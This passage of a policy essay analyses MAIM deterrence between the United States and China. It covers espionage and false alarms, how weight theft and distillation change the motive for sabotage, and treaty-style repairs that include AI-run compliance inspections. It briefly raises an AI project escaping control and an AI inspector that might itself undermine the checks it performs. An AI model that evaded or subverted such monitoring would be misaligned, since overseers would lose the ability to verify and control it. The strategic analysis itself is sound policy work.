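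2. **Speed.** A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival has understood what happened.
3. **Dispersal.** At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, and a foreign service would have to watch them all.
4. **Provocation.** Watching a rival closely requires espionage, which can itself cause a crisis. The rival will respond with secrecy and perhaps with false information that makes its project look less advanced.

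Arnold's main example of misleading signs is R1, a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models required, which it credited to better algorithms. Arnold quotes *The Cipher Brief*, an American security publication, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. *The Cipher Brief* inferred that American intelligence had given no warning. The inference is plausible but indirect, because officials can be surprised even by something their analysts had told them.

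Arnold thinks China can observe American AI projects more easily than the United States can observe Chinese ones. American laboratories have lax security and work in an open society, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. The United States benefits, however, from Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models. If Arnold is right, and Harris and Harris are right that China has already penetrated every leading American laboratory, then better American security would mostly reduce what China can see. China is also the state that would have to deter an American bid for dominance.

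### False alarms and missed threats

These invented numbers illustrate how much it could matter if a government can observe less of its rivals' work. Suppose it suspects 1,000 projects, of which 10% are threatening. With good espionage, it detects 90% of the threatening projects and raises false alarms over 10% of the others. After its rivals harden their laboratories, it detects 60% of the threatening projects and raises false alarms over 30% of the others.

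| | Good espionage | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening projects detected, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Threatening projects missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms, out of 900 ordinary projects | 90 | 270 |
| All alarms | 180 | 330 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90 ÷ 180 = 50% | 60 ÷ 330 = 18% |

False alarms would rise because the government would have to rely on outward signs, such as chip purchases, that ordinary projects share. It might also treat the hardening itself as suspicious. In this example, the rise in false alarms makes alarms less reliable than the drop in detection would on its own. If detection fell to 60% and false alarms stayed at 10%, 40% of alarms would still be correct, compared with only 25% if false alarms rose to 30% and detection stayed at 90%.

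The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common threatening projects are. If half of the suspected projects were threatening, 90% of alarms would be correct with good espionage and 67% after hardening.

By MAIM's reasoning, a state that missed a threat could lose its independence, or the project could escape control and endanger everyone. A false alarm could lead a state to destroy a data centre that serves hospitals and businesses, and its rival could then retaliate. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service and mistaking this for a race to superintelligence.

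Whether an alarm justifies an attack depends on how bad it would be to miss a threat compared with attacking an innocent project. If 50% of alarms are correct, an attack makes sense only if missing a threat would be worse. At 18%, there are 270 false alarms for every 60 correct ones, so missing a threat would have to be at least 4.5 times as bad. A government that feared for its survival might accept those odds, but one that expected nuclear retaliation might not, and its rivals could then doubt that it would act at all.

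Poor visibility also gives the rival less reason to hold back. Suppose the government attacks whenever it has an alarm. With good espionage, a state that makes a bid has a 90% chance of being attacked and a state that refrains has a 10% chance, so refraining lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. After hardening, the chances are 60% and 30%, so refraining lowers the risk by only 30 points, and a state that complied could not rely on being left alone. When Anthropic announced that it was delaying a training run, for example, a foreign government could hardly have confirmed the delay from the air.

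The government could look again before acting. With good espionage, each alarm multiplies the odds that a project is threatening by nine (90% divided by 10%), so one alarm raises them from 1:9 to even. After hardening, each alarm only doubles the odds, so passing even odds takes four independent alarms. Four reports based on the same satellite pictures would not be independent, and gathering better evidence takes time.

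### Whether MAIM is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja agree with Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence. A government that had never heard of MAIM would still fear its rivals' projects and might attack too early or by mistake. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. MAIM would at least give governments milder steps to take first and a reason to talk.

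They also dispute that rivals would have too little time to act. They say most projections put the time from the start of an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would be plenty. Arnold is thinking of the much faster takeoff described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which could take minutes, hours or days. In that case, espionage would be of little use even if the laboratory's security were lax.

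Their reply is a good objection to rejecting MAIM and letting the race continue, since states would then face the same uncertainty without any agreed way of handling it. The reply does not show that threats of sabotage will deter a state whose rivals can barely see what it is doing. It also counts against strict secrecy, with or without MAIM, because if poor visibility makes every race more dangerous, so does security that reduces visibility.

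MAIM could make errors more or less harmful. Having cyberattacks ready would make it easier to act on a mistaken alarm. But a government that starts with covert sabotage does less harm when it is wrong, since a spoiled training run is a much smaller loss than a bombed data centre. Very strong security makes mistakes more likely and also rules out the mildest ways of acting on them.

### How much an insider can tell

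Even people inside a laboratory can find it hard to judge how close it is to a red line. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

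METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The published risk report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version added that a factor of more than two seemed plausible, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts. A foreign government that relied on published reports would have missed that caveat.

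Eleven weeks would be a large part of an intelligence recursion that lasted only months. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and an intelligence service could assign many more. But the service's officers couldn't interview Anthropic's researchers openly or ask for missing data.

MIRI argues that the difficulty may persist because AI will take over research gradually, so a state can move towards a recursion in small steps, none of which clearly crosses a line. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model's abilities can grow much greater after its initial training. MIRI therefore prefers earlier red lines that outsiders can check more easily, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres. These limits would delay some of AI's benefits, and they would have to be tighter if frontier models need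 fewer chips than outsiders supposed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines need not be precise. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke an American nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. However, a country knows at once when its power grid fails. A vague threshold can deter when both sides will notice a violation, but deterrence is much less certain when the violation takes place inside a company's computers.

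### Access that also lets the observer copy

Arms control can fail for a related reason, as the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Agreements to limit weapons would save both sides money, but they have historically been very uncommon. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because monitoring has to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored. An inspector who counts missiles may also learn where they are and how to destroy them. If no amount of access satisfies both sides, they keep arming. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

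The trade-off is different under MAIM because states that accept mutual vulnerability already expect rivals to be able to disable a dangerous project. They have less reason to worry that an observer will learn how to do so, and more reason to worry that it will copy their work. The methods that show how advanced a laboratory is could also help the observer catch up, and Arnold warns that monitoring a rival's progress is very close to stealing its secrets. An intelligence officer who read researchers' messages to find out whether a recursion had begun would also learn their ideas.

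Anthropic's dealings with METR show a mild version of this problem, since the two organisations cooperate. Anthropic let METR publish its most general conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers had to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence. An American laboratory would have much more reason to withhold such evidence from the Chinese government, which would have much less reason to trust conclusions about the laboratory that it couldn't check.

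Some information helps a rival judge a threat without helping it much to copy the work. Examples are the share of a laboratory's computing that goes to research and how much of that research AI carries out. Training methods help with both judging and copying. Model weights are the hardest case, because anyone who obtains them to test what a model can do also has the model, which changes the capability gap they wanted to measure.

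A single published figure can also mislead. Kaplan's charts show that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An observer who saw only the loss would have thought Anthropic was making no progress. Rivals would therefore want several measures and a way to check them, either through espionage or through inspections that they would first have to persuade the other side to accept.

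Protecting weights doesn't have to hide all of this. Software that stops staff from copying the weights file doesn't conceal how a company divides its computing power or make researchers' messages harder for a foreign intelligence service to read. Isolated networks and strict vetting protect the weights too, but they cut off most of what a rival could learn about the project. A strategy that relies on MAIM should therefore favor controls on the weights themselves where these are enough to keep out rogue actors, since general secrecy about a project weakens deterrence.

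## Work out how weight theft changes the reason to sabotage

A state that is falling behind in AI can try to hold its rival back or try to catch up, for example by stealing the rival's model. Weight security therefore affects a state's motive for sabotage as well as its means. A state that can copy its rival's best model at any time has less to fear from that rival and less reason to sabotage it. If theft becomes impossible, sabotage may be the only way left to avoid falling behind.

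### Theft as a substitute for sabotage

MAIM's escalation ladder puts theft of weights on the same rung as secret tampering, although theft leaves the victim's project running. A defender of *Superintelligence Strategy* offers a reason in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article. The commenter argues that the danger to a state comes from the capability gap, meaning how far one state's best AI is ahead of another's. Sabotage narrows this gap by slowing the leader, and theft narrows it by moving the follower forward, so the commenter calls theft "arguably a type of maiming attack".

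Wildeford and Delaney use the same fact against MAIM. They thought that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. Delaney adds that if the weaker state can keep stealing weights while AI research speeds up, a large lead may never open, in which case the weaker state would have no need for sabotage.

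That outcome would be peaceful, but MAIM's supporters would have reason to dislike it. A threat of sabotage restrains a leader only if the rival has a motive to carry it out. If theft were easy, the leader could continue an intelligence recursion, expecting its rival to wait and copy the result. A stolen copy also does not protect the rival if the leader loses control of its AI, and the rival could use the copy to attempt its own recursion.

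Stealing weights has limits as a way of catching up, because the thief gains the model's capability but not the chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on both. If two states have the same model, the one with five times as many chips can run five times as many AI workers. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models as the United States.

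Banerjee adds in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief would learn little about AI research from the weights alone. A stolen model also goes out of date, so a thief that cannot build the next one has to steal again. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks OpenAI's chips and scale. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, since Russia has no other way to compete.

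### A rule for when an attack pays

This formula is only an illustration with invented numbers, but it makes the argument easier to test. Let L be what the rival loses if it falls far behind, t the chance that theft closes the gap, q the chance that an attack works, and C what the rival loses by attacking.

If the rival does nothing, it avoids the loss only when theft closes the gap, so its expected loss is (1 − t)L. An attack that works prevents this loss. Since it works with probability q, the attack is worth q(1 − t)L on average, and the rival attacks when

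q(1 − t)L > C.

Suppose that L is 100 and that the attacker's downside is 20 for a cyberattack and 50 for a physical attack, because a physical attack carries a greater risk of war. Better security makes theft less likely to succeed, and it also cuts a cyberattack's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. A physical attack's chance of success stays at 0.6 because a missile doesn't need access to the laboratory's network.

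| Security | Chance that theft closes the gap | Value of a cyberattack (cost 20) | Value of a physical attack (cost 50) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14 | 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 12 | Neither |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 100 = 42 | Only a cyberattack |
| High | 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.95 × 100 = 9.5 | 0.6 × 0.95 × 100 = 57 | Only a physical attack |

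At low security, the rival could easily sabotage the project but would rather steal its weights. At medium security, it can no longer count on theft, and its hackers can still do damage. At high security, it has the strongest motive to attack but can hardly do so from within, so its remaining option is a missile strike.

On these numbers, the medium level that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends looks best, since it is the only one at which a threat of cyberattack would be believable. Some protection against theft by superpowers also seems to help MAIM, because it gives superpowers a reason to carry out their threats. Delaney advises against SL5 partly out of the same concern, because a rival that can sabotage a project by cyberattack is less likely to use missiles.

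### How easily the result changes

The most doubtful number in the example is the 0.3 chance of theft at medium security. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a superpower may still steal the weights at that level. If China instead had a 0.7 chance of closing the gap by theft, a cyberattack would be worth only 15, and no attack would be worthwhile.

Each row below changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

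| Security | Change | Value of the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Theft closes the gap 70% of the time, not 80% | Cyberattack rises from 14 to 21 | A cyberattack pays |
| Medium | Theft closes the gap 70% of the time, not 30% | Cyberattack falls from 35 to 15 | No attack pays |
| High | A physical attack works 50% of the time, not 60% | Physical attack falls from 57 to 47.5 | No attack pays |

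The pattern also requires L, which measures how much the rival fears falling behind, to be between about 88 and 119. Below 88, a physical attack is not worthwhile for the rival even at high security. Above 119, it is worthwhile at medium security too, although a cyberattack remains the better choice there until L is far higher.

A strategist should therefore not use the formula to choose a security level. Its more dependable result is that making theft harder strengthens the motive for every kind of attack if the rival mainly fears being left behind. Nobody knows the numbers that determine whether and how the rival would then attack.

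### What the rule leaves out

The formula leaves out the rival's fear that the leader will lose control of its AI, and theft does not reduce that fear. Suppose this fear adds 10 to what a successful attack would save the rival. At low security, a cyberattack is then worth 0.7 × (20 + 10) = 21, just enough to justify it. Easy theft would therefore remove the motive for sabotage only if the rival government worried much more about domination than about loss of control.

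Retaliation counts only as part of an attack's cost, but the leader can change that cost. If a physical attack brought an extra 10% chance of retaliation that did 100 units of damage, its cost would rise from 50 to 60, and the attack would no longer be worthwhile at high security. Delaney expects that a public American promise to respond forcefully would make China more reluctant to attack.

The formula covers only attacking and waiting, but the rival can also bargain. At high security, the rival's expected loss is 95 if it waits and 88 if it attacks physically. The 88 is 50 from the attack itself plus a 40% chance of losing 95 anyway. Attacking is only slightly better than waiting, and the rival should accept any reliable agreement with an expected loss below 88. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably also limit its own AI development in exchange for an American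 slowdown.

Small steps also create what Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing problem". If the leader advances in ten steps and its rival loses 10 from each, a cyberattack against a single step at medium security is worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 = 3.5 to the rival. A rival that judged each step separately would never attack, although it would lose 100 over the ten steps. A rival that looked ahead might attack at the first step, but only if it were confident that the others would follow.

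Neither side knows the true values in the formula. The rival has to guess whether its next theft will succeed, and the leader has to guess how the rival sees its chances. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so American leaders might mistake a serious threat for a bluff. They might also take a threat seriously and hold back before anyone attacks. The formula shows when an attack would benefit the rival, but if deterrence succeeds, that attack never happens.

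The formula also treats security as fixed, so it leaves out a danger of improving security. Suppose a laboratory with low security announces that it will soon have high security. Its rival can still sabotage it with a 70% chance of success, but will soon have only a 5% chance of closing the gap by theft. A model stolen now would go out of date, so the rival has to plan for when theft is harder. A cyberattack before the change is worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 100 = 66.5, compared with 14 if security were going to stay low. The period just before an upgrade could therefore be more dangerous than earlier or later periods.

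### Theft followed by sabotage

National security professionals described to Harris and Harris a sequence in which China copies an American laboratory's work and then sabotages the laboratory. This conflicts with the idea that theft replaces sabotage. A thief that only wants to keep up can stop once it has the model, but one that wants to win has a new reason to attack, because disabling the original would leave it with the best working copy.

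To include this prize in the formula, suppose that overtaking the leader is worth 15 to the rival. At low security, a cyberattack is then worth 0.7 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 15) = 22.4, where 0.2 is the chance that the rival would otherwise be left behind and 0.8 is the chance that it has caught up and could move ahead. The attack is now worthwhile for the rival, even though theft is still easy and the prize is small compared with the 100 it would lose by falling behind.

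Harris and Harris have some evidence for the theft. In an investigation from 2022 to early 2024, anonymous laboratory insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. The claim that sabotage would follow the theft is a forecast by the people they interviewed, who thought it a very real possibility under the conditions of the time.

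China would also need chips and research skill as well as a copy of the weights, because in this scenario Chinese companies complete the superintelligence themselves. Sabotage could give them time by keeping the American laboratory from moving further ahead. The more slowly the companies worked, the longer the sabotage would have to last, and the more likely the United States would be to discover who was responsible.

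Harris and Harris conclude that until American laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose," and they want security to create that lead. A defender of MAIM who accepted their account of the theft could instead conclude that China would have little reason to attack if it were content with equality. Much of this disagreement is about what China wants.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows the effects of one theft over several months. It shares its name with the tabletop exercise in which players sabotaged each other's projects. In the scenario, the leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese counterpart is DeepCent. By mid-2026, OpenBrain has reached RAND's SL3, about the level that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Chinese intelligence thinks it can still steal the weights, but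 perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that they may be unable to steal.

They wait, and in February 2027 their spies and hackers steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. The American president retaliates by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent. By then, 40% of China's AI computing power is in a single development zone that China has cut off from outside networks and divided internally. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

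In *AI 2027*, theft does lead to sabotage, but the victim carries it out. The formula covers only the state that is behind, whereas the attacker here is the leader, which has just lost part of its lead and wants to punish the thief. A government that left its weights exposed in the hope of keeping the peace would have to consider whether it could tolerate their theft.

The scenario also shows that one theft may achieve little. By August, DeepCent has adapted Agent-2 and put it to work but advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. China has 10% of the world's computing power, and OpenBrain has 20%. Half the pace is plausible because, in the formula Tadepalli uses for research progress, halving both the chips for experiments and the labour AI supplies would halve the pace.

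China is only two months behind by then, but its AI speeds up research tenfold, while America's speeds it up 25-fold. A short lag can therefore become a large gap in capability, as the defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article also warns. China has lost its last spy and expects to have to train its own models from then on. Its doves propose another attempt to steal the weights, while its hawks want action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

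The American government, meanwhile, asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. This resembles the high-security row of the table with the sides reversed, because planners turn to missiles once a project is hard to hack. *AI 2027* is a scenario, so it cannot show that governments would behave this way, but it describes in detail how theft could reduce one side's disadvantage in the same rivalry and still bring both sides closer to war.

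### Distillation

Weight security blocks only one way of copying a model. Another is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, so securing them doesn't prevent distillation. A company that sells access to its model has to send out the answers that a distiller needs.

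In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost.

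Some details of the advisory should be treated with caution. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek first released R1 more than six months before GPT-5 came out, so data from GPT-5 could only have gone into later versions. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. If they are right, the low cost that surprised American officials came partly from the use of American models as well as from DeepSeek's algorithms.

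Accounts differ on how much of China's progress distillation explains. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, an American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason", according to Just Security.

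Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. American officials have an interest in stressing it and people close to Chinese developers have an interest in playing it down, but both sides accept that it helps. That is enough to matter for MAIM, because a rival can use distillation to narrow the gap without stealing any weights.

Suppose that when theft fails, distillation still closes the gap 20% of the time. At high security, a physical attack is then worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 100 = 45.6, which is less than its cost of 50. With these numbers, distillation, which weight security cannot stop, removes the case for a missile strike. Cutting off distillation would restore that case, just as better weight security strengthens the motive for sabotage by making theft harder.

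Cutting off distillation completely would be difficult. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that companies may be able to stop direct attempts, but that conversations bought from third parties are harder to control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as detection improves (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). If he is right, Chinese companies that rely on distillation could fall behind quickly, and their government might then look for other ways to close the gap.

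The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful to copy. This mildly interferes with a rival's training, and the rival can't prevent it by isolating its network, because it brings the answers in itself. The tactic may not work for long, since the agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers for signs of such countermeasures.

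Distillation creates a separate problem for keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest model from Zhipu (which the agencies call Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Zhipu published its model's weights, and the committee says that anyone can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. So even if a laboratory protected its own weights perfectly, terrorists could still get comparable abilities from a foreign competitor's public model.

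It is unclear how much distillation contributed to that result. The agencies say that Zhipu distilled other American models, but Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so Zhipu could not have copied its answers as an ordinary customer. Zhipu may have started by distilling weaker models and made the remaining progress through its own research.

Distillation works best against models that companies sell, and a state attempting an intelligence recursion would probably keep its strongest models to itself. If the leader had also secured its weights against superpowers, the rival would lose both distillation and weight theft as ways of copying those models when it had most to fear from falling behind.

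## Choose a repair when the two recommendations conflict

A strategy needs a repair if it calls for laboratories to keep out a superpower, or if ordinary security improvements are starting to keep one out. The table lists six repairs and what each gives up.

| Repair | Who proposes or describes it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Stop short of SL5 | Delaney, for people who prefer MAIM to an American race | Protection of weights against the strongest states |
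| Secure the weights but leave data centres exposed | Hendrycks and colleagues, for the data centres | Physical defence of data centres |
| Use inspections and joint off-switches | Hendrycks and colleagues | Some secrecy, and sole control of one's own chips |
| Draw the red line at chips and computing power | MIRI | Some benefits of AI well short of superintelligence |
| Harden, and threaten retaliation | Wildeford and Delaney, who call it risky | Mutual vulnerability |
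| Develop SL5 tools but hold them back | Nevo | Immediate protection against the strongest states |

### Stopping short of SL5

Delaney lists four policies for people who prefer MAIM. Governments would build data centres away from military and civilian infrastructure, forgo SL5, make China more aware of the dangers of a race, and prepare war plans so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's project. Delaney expects that forgoing SL5 would make missiles less necessary and let rivals see more of each other's work.

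This limit is looser than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A laboratory that stops short of SL5 can still adopt SL4, which would leave a rival dependent on a few expensive operations prepared well in advance. Both limits assume that theft by a superpower is tolerable and that laboratories can avoid having either too little security or too much.

A government could test the second assumption with two teams of friendly hackers. The first would use the methods of the most capable states and could come from the quarterly exercises that Nevo proposes. The second would have only the budget and skills of a terrorist group. The repair is working if the first team gets in and the second does not. If both get in, security is too weak, and if neither does, MAIM has probably lost its covert means of sabotage. But Nevo also wants laboratories to fix critical flaws quickly after each exercise,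 and this repair would require them to leave some of the first team's routes open.

### What Delaney's estimate implies for security

Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months at about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). A government that weakened security to support deterrence would make theft easier whether or not deterrence worked.

Even 25% overstates what forgoing SL5 would achieve, because MAIM might still work if laboratories had SL5. The gain is the difference between MAIM's chance of working without SL5 and its chance with it. Suppose SL5 would force China to rely mostly on missiles, reducing the second probability, that China carries out attacks causing such a delay, from 60% to 40%. The 40% is invented, and the other figures are Delaney's.

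| Outcome | With SL5 | Without SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| China attacks and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 16.8% | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 25.2% |
| China attacks and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 11.2% | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 16.8% |

Forgoing SL5 would then add 8.4 percentage points to the chance of the outcome that MAIM's supporters want, and 5.6 points to the chance that China attacks and the United States carries on. Carrying on could mean war, or only moving the work to better-protected sites. The danger might be smaller without SL5, because more of the attacks would be cyberattacks.

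The government also has to count the added risk of theft. If China had a 60% chance of stealing the weights without SL5 and a 10% chance with it, forgoing SL5 would raise the risk by 50 percentage points. Ignoring the risk of war, a slowdown would then have to be worth about six times as much as preventing a theft (50 ÷ 8.4). Someone who thinks a rushed superintelligence could kill everyone may easily value a slowdown that highly, but someone who mainly fears losing the American lead probably won't.

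### Proving a cyber capability without losing it

MAIM has another difficulty wherever it relies on cyberattack, because a state that proves it can hack a laboratory helps the laboratory shut it out. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, call this the cyber commitment problem. A nuclear power can display its missiles because its enemies can do little to stop them even after seeing them. But a threat to hack a network reveals what to repair if it is detailed enough to be convincing, and the target can't distinguish a vaguer threat from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, while defenders needed only weeks after its discovery to patch the flaws it used.

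They allow some exceptions. A reputation for skill can discourage rivals in general, and the United States probably gained one when Stuxnet became public, though it had not wanted the publicity. Some intrusions may also take so long to remove that an attacker can reveal them and still use them for a while.

Reputation may be enough for the basic form of MAIM, since Hendrycks and Khoja think that the mere risk of sabotage can deter. But they also want states to use mild attacks as warnings, and each warning may use up one of the attacker's ways into a laboratory. Suppose a state has three independent ways in, each with a 50% chance of working when needed. The chance that at least one works is 87.5%. If the state uses one up as a warning, the chance falls to 75%. A state with only one way in would have none left after a warning. Better security leaves a rival with fewer ways in, which makes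 it less willing to warn and more likely to wait and then strike without notice.

Proof of capability might not help much, even if providing it had no downside. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes research in which cyber threats were less effective than nuclear ones at making players change their plans. The researchers inferred that the players saw cyber threats differently, not that they doubted the threatener's capability.

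### Leaving data centres exposed

In the second repair, laboratories secure their weights but leave their buildings open to attack. One advantage is that a state can demonstrate a missile without losing the ability to use it, and a laboratory cannot fix a data centre's exposure with a software update. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites for data centres and understandings against fortifying them, modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

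The treaty limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. According to FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each side could defend two areas, later cut to one, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles in each. One area could protect the capital and the other a field of missile silos. Neither side could build a nationwide defence, or develop sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems. Each side's missiles could therefore still reach most of the other's territory, so either side could retaliate after an attack. The signatories expected the limits to help curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

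An AI agreement could copy this structure. Each state might store weights at one or two heavily protected sites and keep its largest training sites above ground and without air defences.

The analogy fails on verification. Each side checked the other's compliance with satellites and similar means, and both promised not to interfere with these or deliberately hide anything from them. These checks were possible because missile launchers and large radars are hard to hide. A laboratory can repair its software, restrict its staff's access or disconnect a network without changing anything a satellite could see. To prove that it had not done so, it would have to let its rival examine its defences, and the rival could use what it learned to steal the weights.

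The treaty's negotiators faced a milder version of this problem with anti-aircraft missiles, which both sides had good reason to own but might upgrade to stop nuclear missiles. They banned such upgrades and any testing of the missiles for that purpose. Security against terrorists could similarly grow into security against superpowers. But a laboratory can test its security in private, which makes those tests harder to observe than missile tests.

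Limits modelled on the treaty therefore suit bunkers and air defences better than computer security. They would still leave data centres exposed to everyone, a drawback that limits on missile defence had to a lesser degree. Iran, which is far from a superpower, hit three of Amazon's data centres with drones in March 2026. An American promise to China not to install air defences would also help any weaker enemy that could reach the site.

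If the weights were also secure against superpowers, missiles would be the main threat rivals had left, and *Against racing to AGI* calls reliance on them dangerously unstable. The second repair is therefore safest when a laboratory's security still leaves a superpower some covert options for sabotage.

The treaty lasted 30 years. Either side could leave with six months' notice, and President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. A nationwide missile defence takes much longer than six months to build, so the other side had time to respond. But six months is long compared with the American lead in AI, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. A state that withdrew from an AI agreement might finish a decisive project before its rival had adjusted.

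New excavation, air-defence batteries or reinforced roofs would show that the arrangement was failing. Successfully spreading large training runs over many small sites would show it too, because a rival could no longer stop a project by hitting one building.

### Inspections that reveal only compliance

The third repair would let a state judge a rival's project without spying on it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems to inspect projects and report only whether they comply with an agreement. Laboratories could then protect their weights as strongly as they liked and still reassure rivals. Such inspections would also ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which monitoring that proves compliance also exposes secrets.

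Inspection by people is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as ready for use, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, but those inspectors work for the plants' own government. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can have foreign inspectors visit any site at short notice, but no state has yet used that right.

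AI inspectors are less mature. Scher describes a system that would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and output only findings that bear on compliance. Companies already use AI to look for bugs in code, and some of those tools could be adapted. But outsiders would need to confirm that the right review took place every time, that nobody could trick the AI reviewer, and that the reviewer was not itself undermining the checks. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research and says some are not ready to implement.

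A more detailed design comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It works in three steps:

1. All data entering or leaving a data centre passes through a device at its boundary.
2. The device computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each piece of data. The foreign inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
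3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to a separate secure facility, which checks it against the work the owner declared without showing it to the inspectors.

Random checks can catch even rare cheating. If the owner misreports one record in every 1,000, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The device would also remove signals that the owner might hide in the timing or labelling of the data.

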